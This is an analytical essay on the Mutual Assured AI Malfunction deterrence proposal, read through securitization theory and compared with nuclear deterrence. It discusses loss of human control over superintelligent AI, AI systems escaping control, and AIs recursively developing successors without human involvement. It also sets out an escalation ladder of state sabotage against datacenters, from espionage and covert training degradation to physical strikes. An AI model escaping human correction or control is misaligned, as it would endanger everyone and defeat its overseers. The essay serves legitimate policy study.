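# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the Securitization of AI Risk

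## What does it mean to securitize a danger, and whose survival counts?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that develop advanced artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, put it forward in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that states are deterred from making a bid for AI dominance because they can expect rivals to sabotage the project. The name is modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. One of the dangers they had in mind is that humans might lose control of an AI system far more capable than themselves, which would threaten people everywhere. Oddly, the proposed remedy for this shared danger is a threat that some states make against others.

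Securitization theory is a theory in international relations about how a danger becomes a matter of security, and what follows when the thing in danger is a nation or humanity. Its main texts predate the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal, and the published debate over the proposal has mostly been about strategy, so applying the theory to the proposal joins two separate literatures.

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that beats every human at chess, or even at mathematics, does not qualify unless it is also far better than people at planning, persuasion, engineering and most other cognitive tasks. The term refers only to ability, not to what such a system would do or who, if anyone, would command it.

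Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which someone controls the system and intends the harm. A government that loses control of its system may endanger its own citizens as much as its rival's, which is why people call the danger shared.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither gains by attacking. It depends on each side's ability to strike back, and would not hold if one side could destroy all the other's weapons at once. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, points out how strange it is that survival has come to depend on the threat of total annihilation.

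### How an issue becomes a security issue

Suppose that old lead pipes make several hundred people in a city ill each year. The council argues over what to do. Engineers price new pipes, one party wants to raise water rates and another objects, and the work gets done slowly or not at all. Then a minister announces that a hostile state has mapped the waterworks and that the nation's survival depends on defending them. Parliament agrees. Soldiers guard the pumping stations, reports on water quality become secret, and the ministry awards contracts without competitive bidding. The pipes still make people ill at the same rate, but the government now handles water outside ordinary politics.

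Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of such a move in *Security* (1998), the central book of the Copenhagen School. *Security* calls securitization "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". In Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), which draws its definition from the book, a securitizing actor presents an issue as an immediate threat to the existence of a referent object, and a relevant audience must accept the claim before the claim can legitimate emergency measures. In the example, the minister is the actor, the nation is the referent object, parliament is the audience, and the soldiers and the secrecy are the emergency measures.

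As Léonard and Kaunert summarise the theory, the actor makes a "securitizing move", but the issue becomes a security issue only if the audience accepts that move. If parliament had rejected the minister's move, the issue would not have been securitized.

The idea comes from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin and John Searle had pointed out that people use speech to act as well as to describe, as when they promise, bet or declare war. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (Vuori, 2024) explains that Wæver built the theory on this observation from the start, in response to a dispute of the late 1980s. Some scholars wanted security studies to extend beyond armies to the environment, the economy and many other topics, while others worried that everything would then count as security. Wæver allowed any topic, provided somebody was presenting it as an existential threat that calls for exceptional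 action. Vuori notes that, although betting requires a speech act, a government can take security measures quietly, without any securitizing speech. It then risks losing public trust because it never asked anyone to accept the measures.

The threat may still be real, and the hostile state may in fact have mapped the waterworks. But the theory is mainly about how an issue comes to be treated as a security matter and what people may do once it is, rather than whether the threat is real. Somebody can therefore believe that superintelligence is extremely dangerous and still ask whether treating it as a security matter will make anyone safer.

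Wæver was wary of securitization. His advice, in Vuori's account, was "less security, more politics", which meant treating religion as religion and the environment as the environment, and arguing about them by the rules of those fields. He called this return to ordinary debate desecuritization. In *Climate Change and Global Security*, Martin (2022) lists several harms that people associate with securitization, including a stronger executive, suspended individual rights, secrecy and state violence. *Progressive and regressive securitisation* describes a later shift in the debate toward the good that securitization might do by putting on the agenda global threats that international society would otherwise ignore. The article argues that much depends on which referent object the actor constructs and whom it excludes.

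Vuori separates the success of a securitizing speech act from the success of the policy that follows. After September 2001 the United States persuaded allies, competitors and even some enemies to join its war on terror, so the securitization was very successful. But the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then exposed the limits of American power, and publicity about torture and surveillance damaged the country's standing even among allies. Success also depends on which audience is persuaded. A movement or an opposition party may convince thousands of people that an issue is a matter of survival and still fail to change the issue's official status, because the people who give moral support are often not the people who can grant powers.

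### When the threatened object is humanity

For some time the theory dealt mainly with states and other collective units that treat each other as friends or enemies, which Buzan and Wæver (2009) call the middle level of world politics. Their article, *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, turned to macrosecuritizations above that level, whose referent object is larger than the state, up to humanity as a whole. They proposed four examples: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the global war on terror. Vuori takes up each of these in his study of China.

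Buzan and Wæver put the Cold War on the same list as climate change because they count four kinds of universal claim. Some actors defend a way of life that they think is best for everybody, as Marxists did. Others claim superior rights for one group, as the Nazis did, or defend an international institution such as sovereignty. Only the fourth kind concerns a physical threat to humanity or the planet, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. So a referent object larger than the state does not by itself bring states together. In the Cold War, each camp claimed to act for something much bigger than a nation and named the other camp as the threat.

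Global security differs from national security in other ways too. Most legal systems give officials extra powers when a government declares a national emergency. Vuori notes that global emergencies generally have no such law behind them, although a pandemic declaration by the World Health Organization could come close. When an international body declares a climate emergency, it acknowledges a grave threat but gives no one new powers. The states that would have to adopt a remedy may also not want it. For example, people who wanted to end the nuclear danger often concluded that states must surrender some of their sovereignty.

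A minister who invokes national security clearly speaks for a national interest, but appeals on behalf of humanity often seem to come from no one in particular. Vuori observes that this can give moral weight to parochial claims. He adds that a state attempting macrosecuritization is bidding for the position of a major power, because other states must then decide whether to respond.

Such claims can organise many smaller ones beneath them. During the Cold War, governments fitted local disputes into the larger struggle. In Indonesia, the authorities extended an older term, "bad elements", to cover socialists, and it fitted well. The war on terror did not take hold there in the same way, even though its promoters also drew on local traditions. Larger claims are not always accepted, and smaller ones sometimes do better. Vuori's earlier work on nuclear weapons suggests that arguments about humanitarian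 harm did more to bring about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons than arguments about the end of civilisation.

### Sears on why states fail to act

The political scientist Nathan Sears extended the theory to threats of human origin that could end civilisation or the species. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy against these threats, with humankind as its referent object. He wanted states and global institutions to provide the protection, partly through mutual restraint. He examined why states so seldom do this in his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023).

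He defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity, and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states respond too weakly to reduce or neutralise the danger. The definition excludes dangers that nobody has raised and warnings from cranks whom everyone ignores.

For the Copenhagen School, a securitization succeeds when the audience accepts it, whereas Sears asks whether states did enough. By his measure, governments could fully accept a warning and sign a treaty but still fail if the treaty left the danger in place.

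He examined ten attempts. Four of them he treated as full or partial successes:

- the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons
- the ban on biological weapons
- the response to the ozone hole
- the response to nuclear winter, the prospect that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet

The other six were international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign over a climate emergency, biodiversity loss and artificial intelligence. Sears studied three of the ten in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 to the time of writing.

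He found that success depended on whether the great powers reached consensus or fell into rivalry. The great powers are both the main speakers and the main audience, because no world authority can both speak and act for humanity. There are two competing accounts of the danger. In humanity securitization, a technology or environmental change threatens everyone, and the remedy is restraint that binds all. National securitization treats another state as the threat and strength as the remedy. The two need not conflict in principle, since no nation outlives humanity, and *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) makes the related point that neglecting humanity's survival defeats national security on its own terms. They conflict in practice because a government that fears falling behind wants speed and secrecy, while inspection and mutual restraint require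 it to accept limits and open its laboratories.

Atomic weapons are the clearest example of this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union could each see that the bomb endangered everyone, but each feared the other more. In 1946 the United States, which already had the bomb, proposed placing atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union would not agree to forgo the bomb until the Americans had given theirs up.

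If a successful macrosecuritization consists of powerful states accepting that a threat demands joint action, then saying that the great powers agreed comes close to describing success and does little to explain it. The dissertation's explanation rests on three underlying conditions: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence domestic groups with a stake in the matter have over the state, and what political leaders believe about the threat. Where these favour the national account, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the danger itself. A case could contradict this claim, but with three detailed cases it is hard to say how much each condition contributes.

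Some of the verdicts are also open to dispute. Haydn Belfield, who knew Sears, asks in his memorial article *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among the successes, given that the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention may pass the Copenhagen School's test, since the governments accepted the claim and signed, but it looks much worse by Sears's own test. The objection is serious because the convention is the only favourable outcome among Sears's three detailed studies. Belfield also suggests that Sears omitted the control of anti-ballistic missiles, where rival great powers did cooperate.

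Sears's verdict on AI reflects the case as it stood in 2022. The following year, *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) noted that the British prime minister had met leaders of the AI industry to discuss existential risk. A meeting is far from an adequate response, but it suggests that the case was still developing when Sears judged it.

### Objections to securing humanity

Sears regarded humanity securitization as the safer path, but Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry doubt that it is safe. They argue that people throughout history have defined "humanity" in ways that exclude others, and that speaking of a single threatened species hides large differences between those who produce extreme risks and those most exposed to them. In practice, whoever already has the power to decide will determine what humanity is and which measures will protect it. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security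 elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states could take charge of existential security, and that dominant interests could pass for the interests of all.

They also question Sears's assumption that the logic of securitization stays the same when the referent object grows from a nation to a planet. The habits of national security developed around sovereignty, exceptional powers and a line between us and them. If those habits carry over, the result could be national security practice on a world scale. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which in their reading ends in planetary surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

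They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat implies a direct causal path to harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that make some future harm possible, and it may be distant and uncertain. Loss of control over AI is mostly a risk in this sense. A rival's datacenter, which has a known owner and location, is much closer to a threat. Although they do not draw this conclusion, anyone who wants emergency measures against AI may therefore find it easier to point to the rival than to the technology, even when the technology was the original worry.

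Hobson and Corry base their argument on conceptual analysis and the long record of violence committed in humanity's name. They do not show that any of Sears's successes worked in the way they fear, and it is hard to see the repair of the ozone layer as a seizure of power. But that repair did not require anyone to police laboratories, and their objection has more force where the proposed remedy involves surveillance or coercion. Sears shared some of this concern. Belfield quotes him as admitting that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" and asking who defines humanity, and for what ends.

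Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, accept that states fail to securitize global threats but explain the failure through ideas about time. To say that something faces an existential threat is to say that its time may run out. Modern people mostly assume that humanity's time has no set end, and the system of sovereign states depends on the same assumption. Anyone who declares that humanity may end therefore calls that system into question, whether they intend to or not. Policy makers inside the system can avoid this through what Uchaev and Kvartalnov call "eternalization," which means interpreting nuclear weapons or climate change as a permanent condition that humanity can manage and live with.

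In an earlier article, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) identified a dilemma in the nuclear case. Believing that humanity's time is finite pushes toward hierarchy among states, but people who continue to believe it is indefinite underrate the danger, which makes nuclear war more conceivable and more probable.

The 2024 article tests the idea on the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. The atomic talks don't help us choose between the explanations, because the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals and Sears can explain the failure equally well. The climate case is more informative because the Cold War ended in those years, and if rivalry were the whole obstacle, the negotiations should have been easier. However, the 1987 agreement to phase down ozone-destroying chemicals counts against the idea, since it involved the same sovereign states and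 presumably the same ideas about time. Perhaps it asked too little of them to challenge the system. Uchaev and Kvartalnov also judge more strictly than Sears. They hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, whereas he gave at least partial credit to the limits on their spread. Both explanations can be true, since a government may distrust its rival and also find it hard to believe in the end of the world firmly enough to change its budget.

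## How would mutual assured AI malfunction work?

Sears found that great powers fail to act together against a shared danger when they fear each other more than the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that fear and proposes using it to produce restraint. The proposal requires only that governments fear each other's AI projects and be able to sabotage them. They don't have to trust each other or care about humanity.

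### Why a rival would want to stop the project

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes the threat to other states if one state tries to build superintelligence first. If the project succeeds and the state loses control of the system, every state will be in danger, including the one that built it. If the state keeps control, it could gain a strategic monopoly, a lead in AI so great that it could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Both outcomes put its rivals' survival at risk, so they have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. MAIM is supposed to deter states from starting such a project because they have much less to gain if they expect rivals to disable it.

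The claim that a strategic monopoly would be dangerous needs more support, because a state with nuclear weapons is very hard to coerce, however far behind it is in other technology. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that launched the paper, Hendrycks concedes that a monopoly would probably require undermining mutual assured destruction, which he calls a high bar. He thinks an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could do this by inventing "superweapons", advances that would put nuclear deterrence in doubt. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he says AI might make the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, or help design a missile defence that could stop whatever weapons survived a first strike.

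Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could build these things. Hendrycks replies that a rival who felt safe would be betting that much greater intelligence would lead to no destabilizing breakthrough, and he doubts that governments would take that bet. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that promises would not help, since Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes. Deterrence depends on whether the rival is afraid, and a government could well fear a weapon that turns out to be impossible.

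Let p be the chance that the racing state loses control of its superintelligence, L the harm to a rival from that loss of control, and M the harm to the rival from a monopoly. If the project succeeds, the rival's expected harm is pL + (1 − p)M, which is at least the smaller of L and M. The rival therefore does not need to know p to know that it faces at least that much expected harm. This helps the argument because estimates of the danger from AI are very unsettled. Hendrycks told Frazier that his own estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome had fallen from about 80 percent to about 50 percent in a few years.

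But the rival does need a rough idea of q, the chance that the project will produce a superintelligence at all, and of C, the cost of sabotage, including the risk of starting a war. If sabotage would certainly work, it is worthwhile when q(pL + (1 − p)M) exceeds C. The dilemma does not determine the size of q or C, and much of the later dispute over whether the threat would work is about these two quantities.

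For this reasoning to hold, as a reader who commented on the launch post pointed out, governments need only believe that superintelligence is possible, not that it would be hard to control. This is right, since a rival still faces the whole of M when p is zero. If everyone were sure that control would fail, the racing state would have good reason to stop without any threat from abroad. The threat is therefore most needed when the racing state is confident that it can keep control. Loss of control does matter in the case of allies, who may not much mind a friendly state's monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even allies would be justified in feeling gravely concerned, because a system that escaped control would threaten them too.

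### Intelligence recursion

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, critics of the proposal, doubt that any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could become a very large one through "intelligence recursion", the proposal's term for AI research and development done by AIs without human involvement. They distinguish this from research in which AI assists people, which already happens.

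*Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a developer that builds one AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, then copies it 10,000 times. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million researchers working around the clock. Hendrycks told Frazier that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers, so this workforce would be several thousand times larger. The example assumes that overall progress becomes only ten times faster, which leaves ample room for bottlenecks such as the number of chips available for experiments. Even at that rate, a decade of AI development would take a single year.

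Suppose the leader starts the year six months ahead and the rival continues at the old pace. By the end of the year the leader has made ten years of progress and the rival one, so the gap is nine and a half years. In practice the rival might steal the results or begin its own recursion, which would narrow the gap. The gap would be larger if each generation of AIs designed the next one faster still. The idea of this acceleration, called an intelligence explosion, is decades old, and Hendrycks credits it to Alan Turing among others.

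Recursion makes both feared outcomes more likely. Its speed could produce a monopoly, and humans who no longer take part in the research would have little chance to notice that a new system was going wrong. The proposal therefore singles out recursion as the activity to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves. They also think most leading AI companies plan to use AIs this way, so a government can't base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong about what recursion would achieve.

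### From spying to open conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They place the options open to a worried state on an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps that grow more severe:

1. Espionage, in which a state's intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly damage the work, so that the system comes out of training worse than its developers expected.
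3. Overt cyberattack, which visibly interrupts the project by disabling equipment or its power supply.
4. Physical strikes on datacenters.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Espionage does no damage by itself, but the other steps depend on it, because a state that cannot see a project does not know whether to attack it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible futures for AI policy, describes a very similar arrangement called "Threat of Sabotage" and notes that states have often sabotaged each other's military technology. In one version of that future, states escalate through these steps, while in another the threat alone leads them to police their own projects and avoid provoking anyone.

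Hendrycks told Frazier that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", since a state could stop a datacenter by disabling the power plant that supplies it. He wants states to develop cyberattacks so that they can make a believable threat without resorting to missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which weighs deterrence against racing, also describes physical attack as a last resort under MAIM. Still, the proposal keeps physical attack as an option, and a state well protected against hackers would have to take it into account.

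The victim of secret sabotage may not know who did it, or even that it happened. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can still deter, because a government that expected rivals to disrupt its project would be wary of investing in it, whether or not it could name the culprit. Rivals would act because they saw the project as an imminent threat, not to punish a state for something it had already done.

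### Why the authors think datacenters cannot be shielded

The threat of sabotage would be a much weaker deterrent if a state could protect its project from attack, most obviously by building underground. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a frontier datacenter is hard to bury because it costs billions of dollars and gives off a lot of heat. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that underground construction would take several times as long as ordinary construction and would divert money from chips. Replacing the chips later would also be hard, and rivals could sabotage the site during the years it was being built.

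A concrete building also offers no protection against spies. Many researchers at American AI companies have backgrounds and family in rival states, and those states could put pressure on them. A government could require security clearances, but Hendrycks thinks the companies would then lose a large part of their workforce. Secrecy would also be difficult, since satellites would detect the building and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Hendrycks and Khoja also consider the supply chains for the best AI hardware so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

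A state could in principle protect its project, but it would fall behind in AI while it did so. The argument therefore depends on how much falling behind would matter to that state, and Hendrycks and Khoja limit it to the near term. It is based on engineering and political judgment, since no state has yet tried to harden a datacenter of this size against another great power. A government that thought it was already far ahead might decide to accept the delay.

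### What exists already and what states would have to build

The proposal both describes the world and makes a recommendation, but the description varies. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. The executive summary says that states are "already approaching" it, and a later answer to a common question says that it "may soon exist". *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time essay that makes the same case, also uses "may soon". Hendrycks was more cautious still in the interview, where he said he was describing where the world might be later and was not claiming that China thought in these terms.

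Weaker wordings, such as the claim in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a MAIM regime may be the default, are easier to defend. MAIM requires AI projects to be vulnerable and rivals to have a motive for attacking them, and there is a fair case that both conditions held in 2025. But deterrence also requires a government considering a bid for dominance to expect an attack. If nobody has threatened one and nobody is worried about it, no one is deterred, even though the datacenters are vulnerable.

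Accounts of what rivals would do differ in a similar way. According to the summary in the launch post, states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, whereas in the version of the paper on the research archive they "may threaten to sabotage" them. A successful threat would leave the datacenter intact. The word "preventively" also matters, because preventive action is taken against a danger that may arise later and preemptive action against one that is imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja write of preemption, which many people find easier to justify. Whether sabotage would be preemptive depends on how close the rival is to superintelligence, which outsiders may find hard to judge.

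By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja had more clearly separated their description of how states would behave from their recommendation of MAIM. They argue that developing superintelligence leads by default to unstructured preemption, in which frightened states attack early and on poor information. MAIM would channel the same fears into a more stable arrangement, if states took steps to maintain it. They answer critics who blame MAIM for the risk of escalation by arguing that any race to superintelligence would bring that risk.

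One commenter on the launch post admired its candor but complained that it presented hoped-for outcomes as inevitable, seemingly to make them come true. The complaint has some force, because a forecast of sabotage can lead governments to expect it, and deterrence consists of that expectation. Hendrycks was open about wanting to spread the idea, telling Frazier that the main task was "socializing it" among officials so that it would be familiar when AI became more important to them.

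### How states would maintain it

Most of the recommended measures are meant to keep AI projects visible and vulnerable, and to prevent an attack on one from turning into a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make its escalation ladder clear in advance. If both governments know that a recursion will prompt a cyberattack on the datacenter, the victim is less likely to mistake that attack for the start of a general war.

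States would also refrain from hardening their projects against each other. In the launch post, Hendrycks recommends security that can keep out terrorists and disloyal insiders, and regards security that can keep out a superpower as extremely hard and much less important. He compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other inspect their territory from the air because less secrecy made everyone more stable. A company would thus have to keep out terrorist groups while remaining vulnerable to foreign intelligence services. The difference in skill may be enough to make this possible, though it is an unusual thing for a government to ask of its most valuable industry.

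Datacenters would be located far from cities. Hendrycks takes the idea from nuclear strategy, where "city avoidance" meant aiming weapons at military bases rather than populations. If a datacenter shares a power plant with a city, an attack on the plant also cuts power to homes and hospitals, and the victim is more likely to respond with force. A remote site with its own power supply would limit the harm and make the threat of sabotage more credible.

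Inspection would give governments better information than spying alone. A state might object to foreign inspectors who could read its code, so the launch post suggests that AIs do the reading and report only a yes or no on whether the project complies with the rules. The technology for this was not ready in 2025, and Hendrycks called for work on it. Under the proposal, states could use their ability to sabotage each other's projects as leverage to obtain these inspections and move from a standoff to enforceable agreements.

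The last measure is to keep advanced AI chips away from rogue actors, by which Hendrycks mostly means terrorists and imprudent regimes. Threatening a datacenter does not deter a group that has no datacenter or does not care about its own survival. Governments would therefore track where chips go and stop smuggling.

If mutual deterrence worked, it would slow AI development on every side. *Against racing to AGI* contrasts this with an ordinary race, in which a state tries to slow its adversary while speeding up its own work. Under mutual deterrence, the state also accepts limits on its own AI development because it faces the same threat.

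### The rest of the strategy

Deterrence is one of three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and the other two address problems that the threat of sabotage cannot solve. One of these, nonproliferation, concerns people who cannot be deterred. Besides controlling chips, governments would protect model weights, the numbers produced in training that make up a finished AI system, because anyone who steals them can run the system. Companies would add safeguards against misuse, much as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks thinks the United States and China could cooperate on nonproliferation, because neither gains from terrorists who can make a virus.

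Competitiveness covers the rivalry that would continue under deterrence. States would adopt AI in their armed forces and make more chips at home, so that an invasion of Taiwan, where much of the supply chain ends, would not cut off their supply. They would also write laws for AI agents and prepare for the political effects of rapid automation. Hendrycks told Frazier that he does not expect companies to stop voluntarily. He wants competition to move into fields such as robotics, drones and chips, where a lead is less likely to alarm a nuclear power.

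Hendrycks and his two coauthors rejected three other strategies before choosing this one. One was a hands-off strategy, which would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters argue that any rule slows innovation and helps China. Hendrycks and his coauthors object that it would let anyone who wanted dangerous capabilities get them, and that it offers no way to respond to a rival's bid for dominance.

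A monopoly strategy would have one project build superintelligence first. Its best-known form is an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Hendrycks expects rival states to sabotage such a project because it would be easy to find and its purpose would be obvious. This objection, like MAIM itself, assumes that rivals would be willing and able to prevent an American monopoly. If they were not, both the objection and the deterrent would fail. Hendrycks also told Frazier that the United States could no longer count on a substantial lead over China.

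The third rejected strategy is a voluntary moratorium, in which states agree to stop AI development, either immediately or when tests reveal a dangerous capability. The authors doubt that states would comply, since armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger the halt and neither side could be sure that the other had stopped. If MAIM worked, it would have much the same immediate result as a moratorium on recursion, because no state would dare to start it. MAIM differs from a voluntary moratorium in how the halt is enforced. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would probably not accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations, which they expect the threat of sabotage to provide.

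## Does it use a shared danger as assured destruction did?

Governments faced a similar problem with the atomic bomb. In 1946 they discussed putting it under international control, and within a generation the two strongest had based their security on threatening to use it.

### From common control to assured destruction

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the American government to support an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The committee doubted that inspectors alone could stop countries from using their atomic programs to make bombs. It also wanted to spread the plants among several countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its soil, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own.

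Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14. He told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", and Lewis-Jones begins his article on existential security with the speech. In the terms of securitization theory, the only state with the bomb was making a securitizing move on behalf of humanity. Baruch had added penalties that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its weapons only once the authority was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, leaving most questions of control for later. Neither side would make its concession first, and although the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, the plan could not work without Soviet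 consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Some people wanted to prevent rivals from getting the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers.

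By the mid-1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, needed a way to decide how many weapons were enough, because the armed services kept asking for more. His criterion, "assured destruction", was that the United States had to be able to absorb a surprise attack and then destroy a certain share of Soviet society. In 1965 he set that share at a quarter to a third of the population and about two thirds of industry. By 1968 he had lowered it to a fifth to a quarter of the population (roughly 50 to 60 million people) and half of industry.

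These figures reflected diminishing returns. Pentagon analysts estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy three quarters of industry. Another 400 would raise deaths to 39 percent but add almost nothing to the industrial damage. McNamara used the criterion mainly to limit the size of the arsenal, but the actual war plans still covered many military sites. Donald Brennan, a strategist who thought the policy perverse, is usually credited with adding the word "mutual", which produced the acronym MAD.

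If safety depends on each side's ability to retaliate, a defence against missiles can be dangerous. A state might be tempted to strike first if it could shoot down the few missiles its victim had left. McNamara explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967. By McNamara's account, Kosygin was furious and said that defence was moral and offence immoral. Five years later the two governments nonetheless signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side to defend only two sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In effect, they agreed to leave nearly all their citizens undefended. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

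Between Baruch's speech and the ABM Treaty, the danger grew and governments began to use it differently. Baruch had described a catastrophe that threatened everybody and could be avoided if states gave up some sovereignty. Under assured destruction, each government made that catastrophe the penalty for attacking its own country. This threat works only while the catastrophe remains possible, so a government that depends on it has reason to resist anything that would rule the catastrophe out, including abolishing nuclear weapons. Considine argues that this logic has trapped both supporters of deterrence and supporters of disarmament in a politics of repetition.

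It is hard to say how well MAD worked, because the absence of nuclear war could be due to deterrence or to luck. Hendrycks and Khoja credit MAD with helping to prevent nuclear war, while Lewis-Jones, following the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, regards deterrence as a gamble that has depended on luck.

### Deterrence as a securitizing move

In *Toward a Securitization Theory of Deterrence* (2019), Amir Lupovici argues that deterrence is itself a securitizing move. A government that relies on a deterrent threat legitimizes the strategy by presenting some danger as existential. In the nuclear case, it has to legitimize two extraordinary measures: threatening the opponent with annihilation and exposing its own population to the same fate.

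Other actors make securitizing moves too, including the state meant to be deterred. Lupovici's *Securitization, Deterrence, and Extended Deterrence by Denial* (2024) identifies five such moves in the war in Ukraine, each responding to the others. Russian leaders presented Ukraine and the West as a threat to justify the invasion. Ukraine made a counter-move to obtain military help, and Russia tried to deter NATO from joining the war by presenting NATO's involvement as a further threat. NATO members then supplied weapons, hoping to convince Russia that fighting on was pointless.

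The NATO policy is an example of deterrence by denial, which means persuading an opponent that an action will fail. Deterrence by punishment means persuading the opponent that the consequences will be too severe even if the action succeeds. Assured destruction is the extreme case of punishment.

In a June 2025 conference paper, *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear deterrence is a national securitization and competes with the securitization of humanity. He thinks deterrence has the advantage partly because nobody has to argue for it anymore. Submarines go on patrol and parliaments pass budgets without speeches about survival, which makes the case for deterrence hard to argue against.

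He also thinks that many advocates of disarmament are pursuing the wrong goal. They try to lower the value that governments place on nuclear weapons, which would return deterrence to ordinary politics. Lewis-Jones would rather declare an emergency on behalf of humanity and place all nuclear weapons under a supranational authority, possibly the UN Security Council. This is close to what Baruch wanted, and Lewis-Jones concedes that it has little chance while the great powers are rivals.

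One part of his argument seems weak. He treats many threats to the state as "symbolic" and nuclear war as a "real-physical" threat.

The attacks of September 2001 fit this distinction because they did not endanger the existence of the American people. But a country about to be invaded by a nuclear power also faces a physical threat, and its government can reasonably worry more about the invasion than about a nuclear war that may never happen.

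In his article on existential security, Lewis-Jones offers another reason why states keep a practice that could destroy them. States want ontological security, a stable sense of who they are, and a long standoff with a familiar enemy can provide it. If he is right, governments that had grown used to a standoff over AI could find it hard to leave, although Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the one they describe to last for decades.

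Neither Lupovici nor Lewis-Jones discusses MAIM, but Lupovici's account of deterrence fits it quite well. Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security" and expect threats of sabotage from "states seeking to secure their own survival". Both of Lupovici's extraordinary measures have counterparts in MAIM, because a state would threaten its rival's AI projects and leave its own open to attack. The obvious difference from MAD is that the state would be exposing datacenters rather than people.

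Lupovici also observes that a threat to deterrence can become a powerful tool for mobilizing support. Hendrycks and Khoja make this kind of argument when they justify sabotage partly by saying that a state seeking complete power could get around mutual assured destruction. Their proposal therefore borrows from nuclear deterrence and also aims, in part, to preserve it.

### How the two doctrines differ

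| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Population and industry | AI projects and, as a last resort, other assets |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance, especially through intelligence recursion |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Effect on the shared danger | Brings the catastrophe about | Stops or delays one possible cause of it |
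| People harmed | Much of both populations, and other countries through nuclear winter | Few, if the attack is confined to the project |
| Cost of restraint | Giving up a first strike that would be suicidal | Postponing a technology that governments want |

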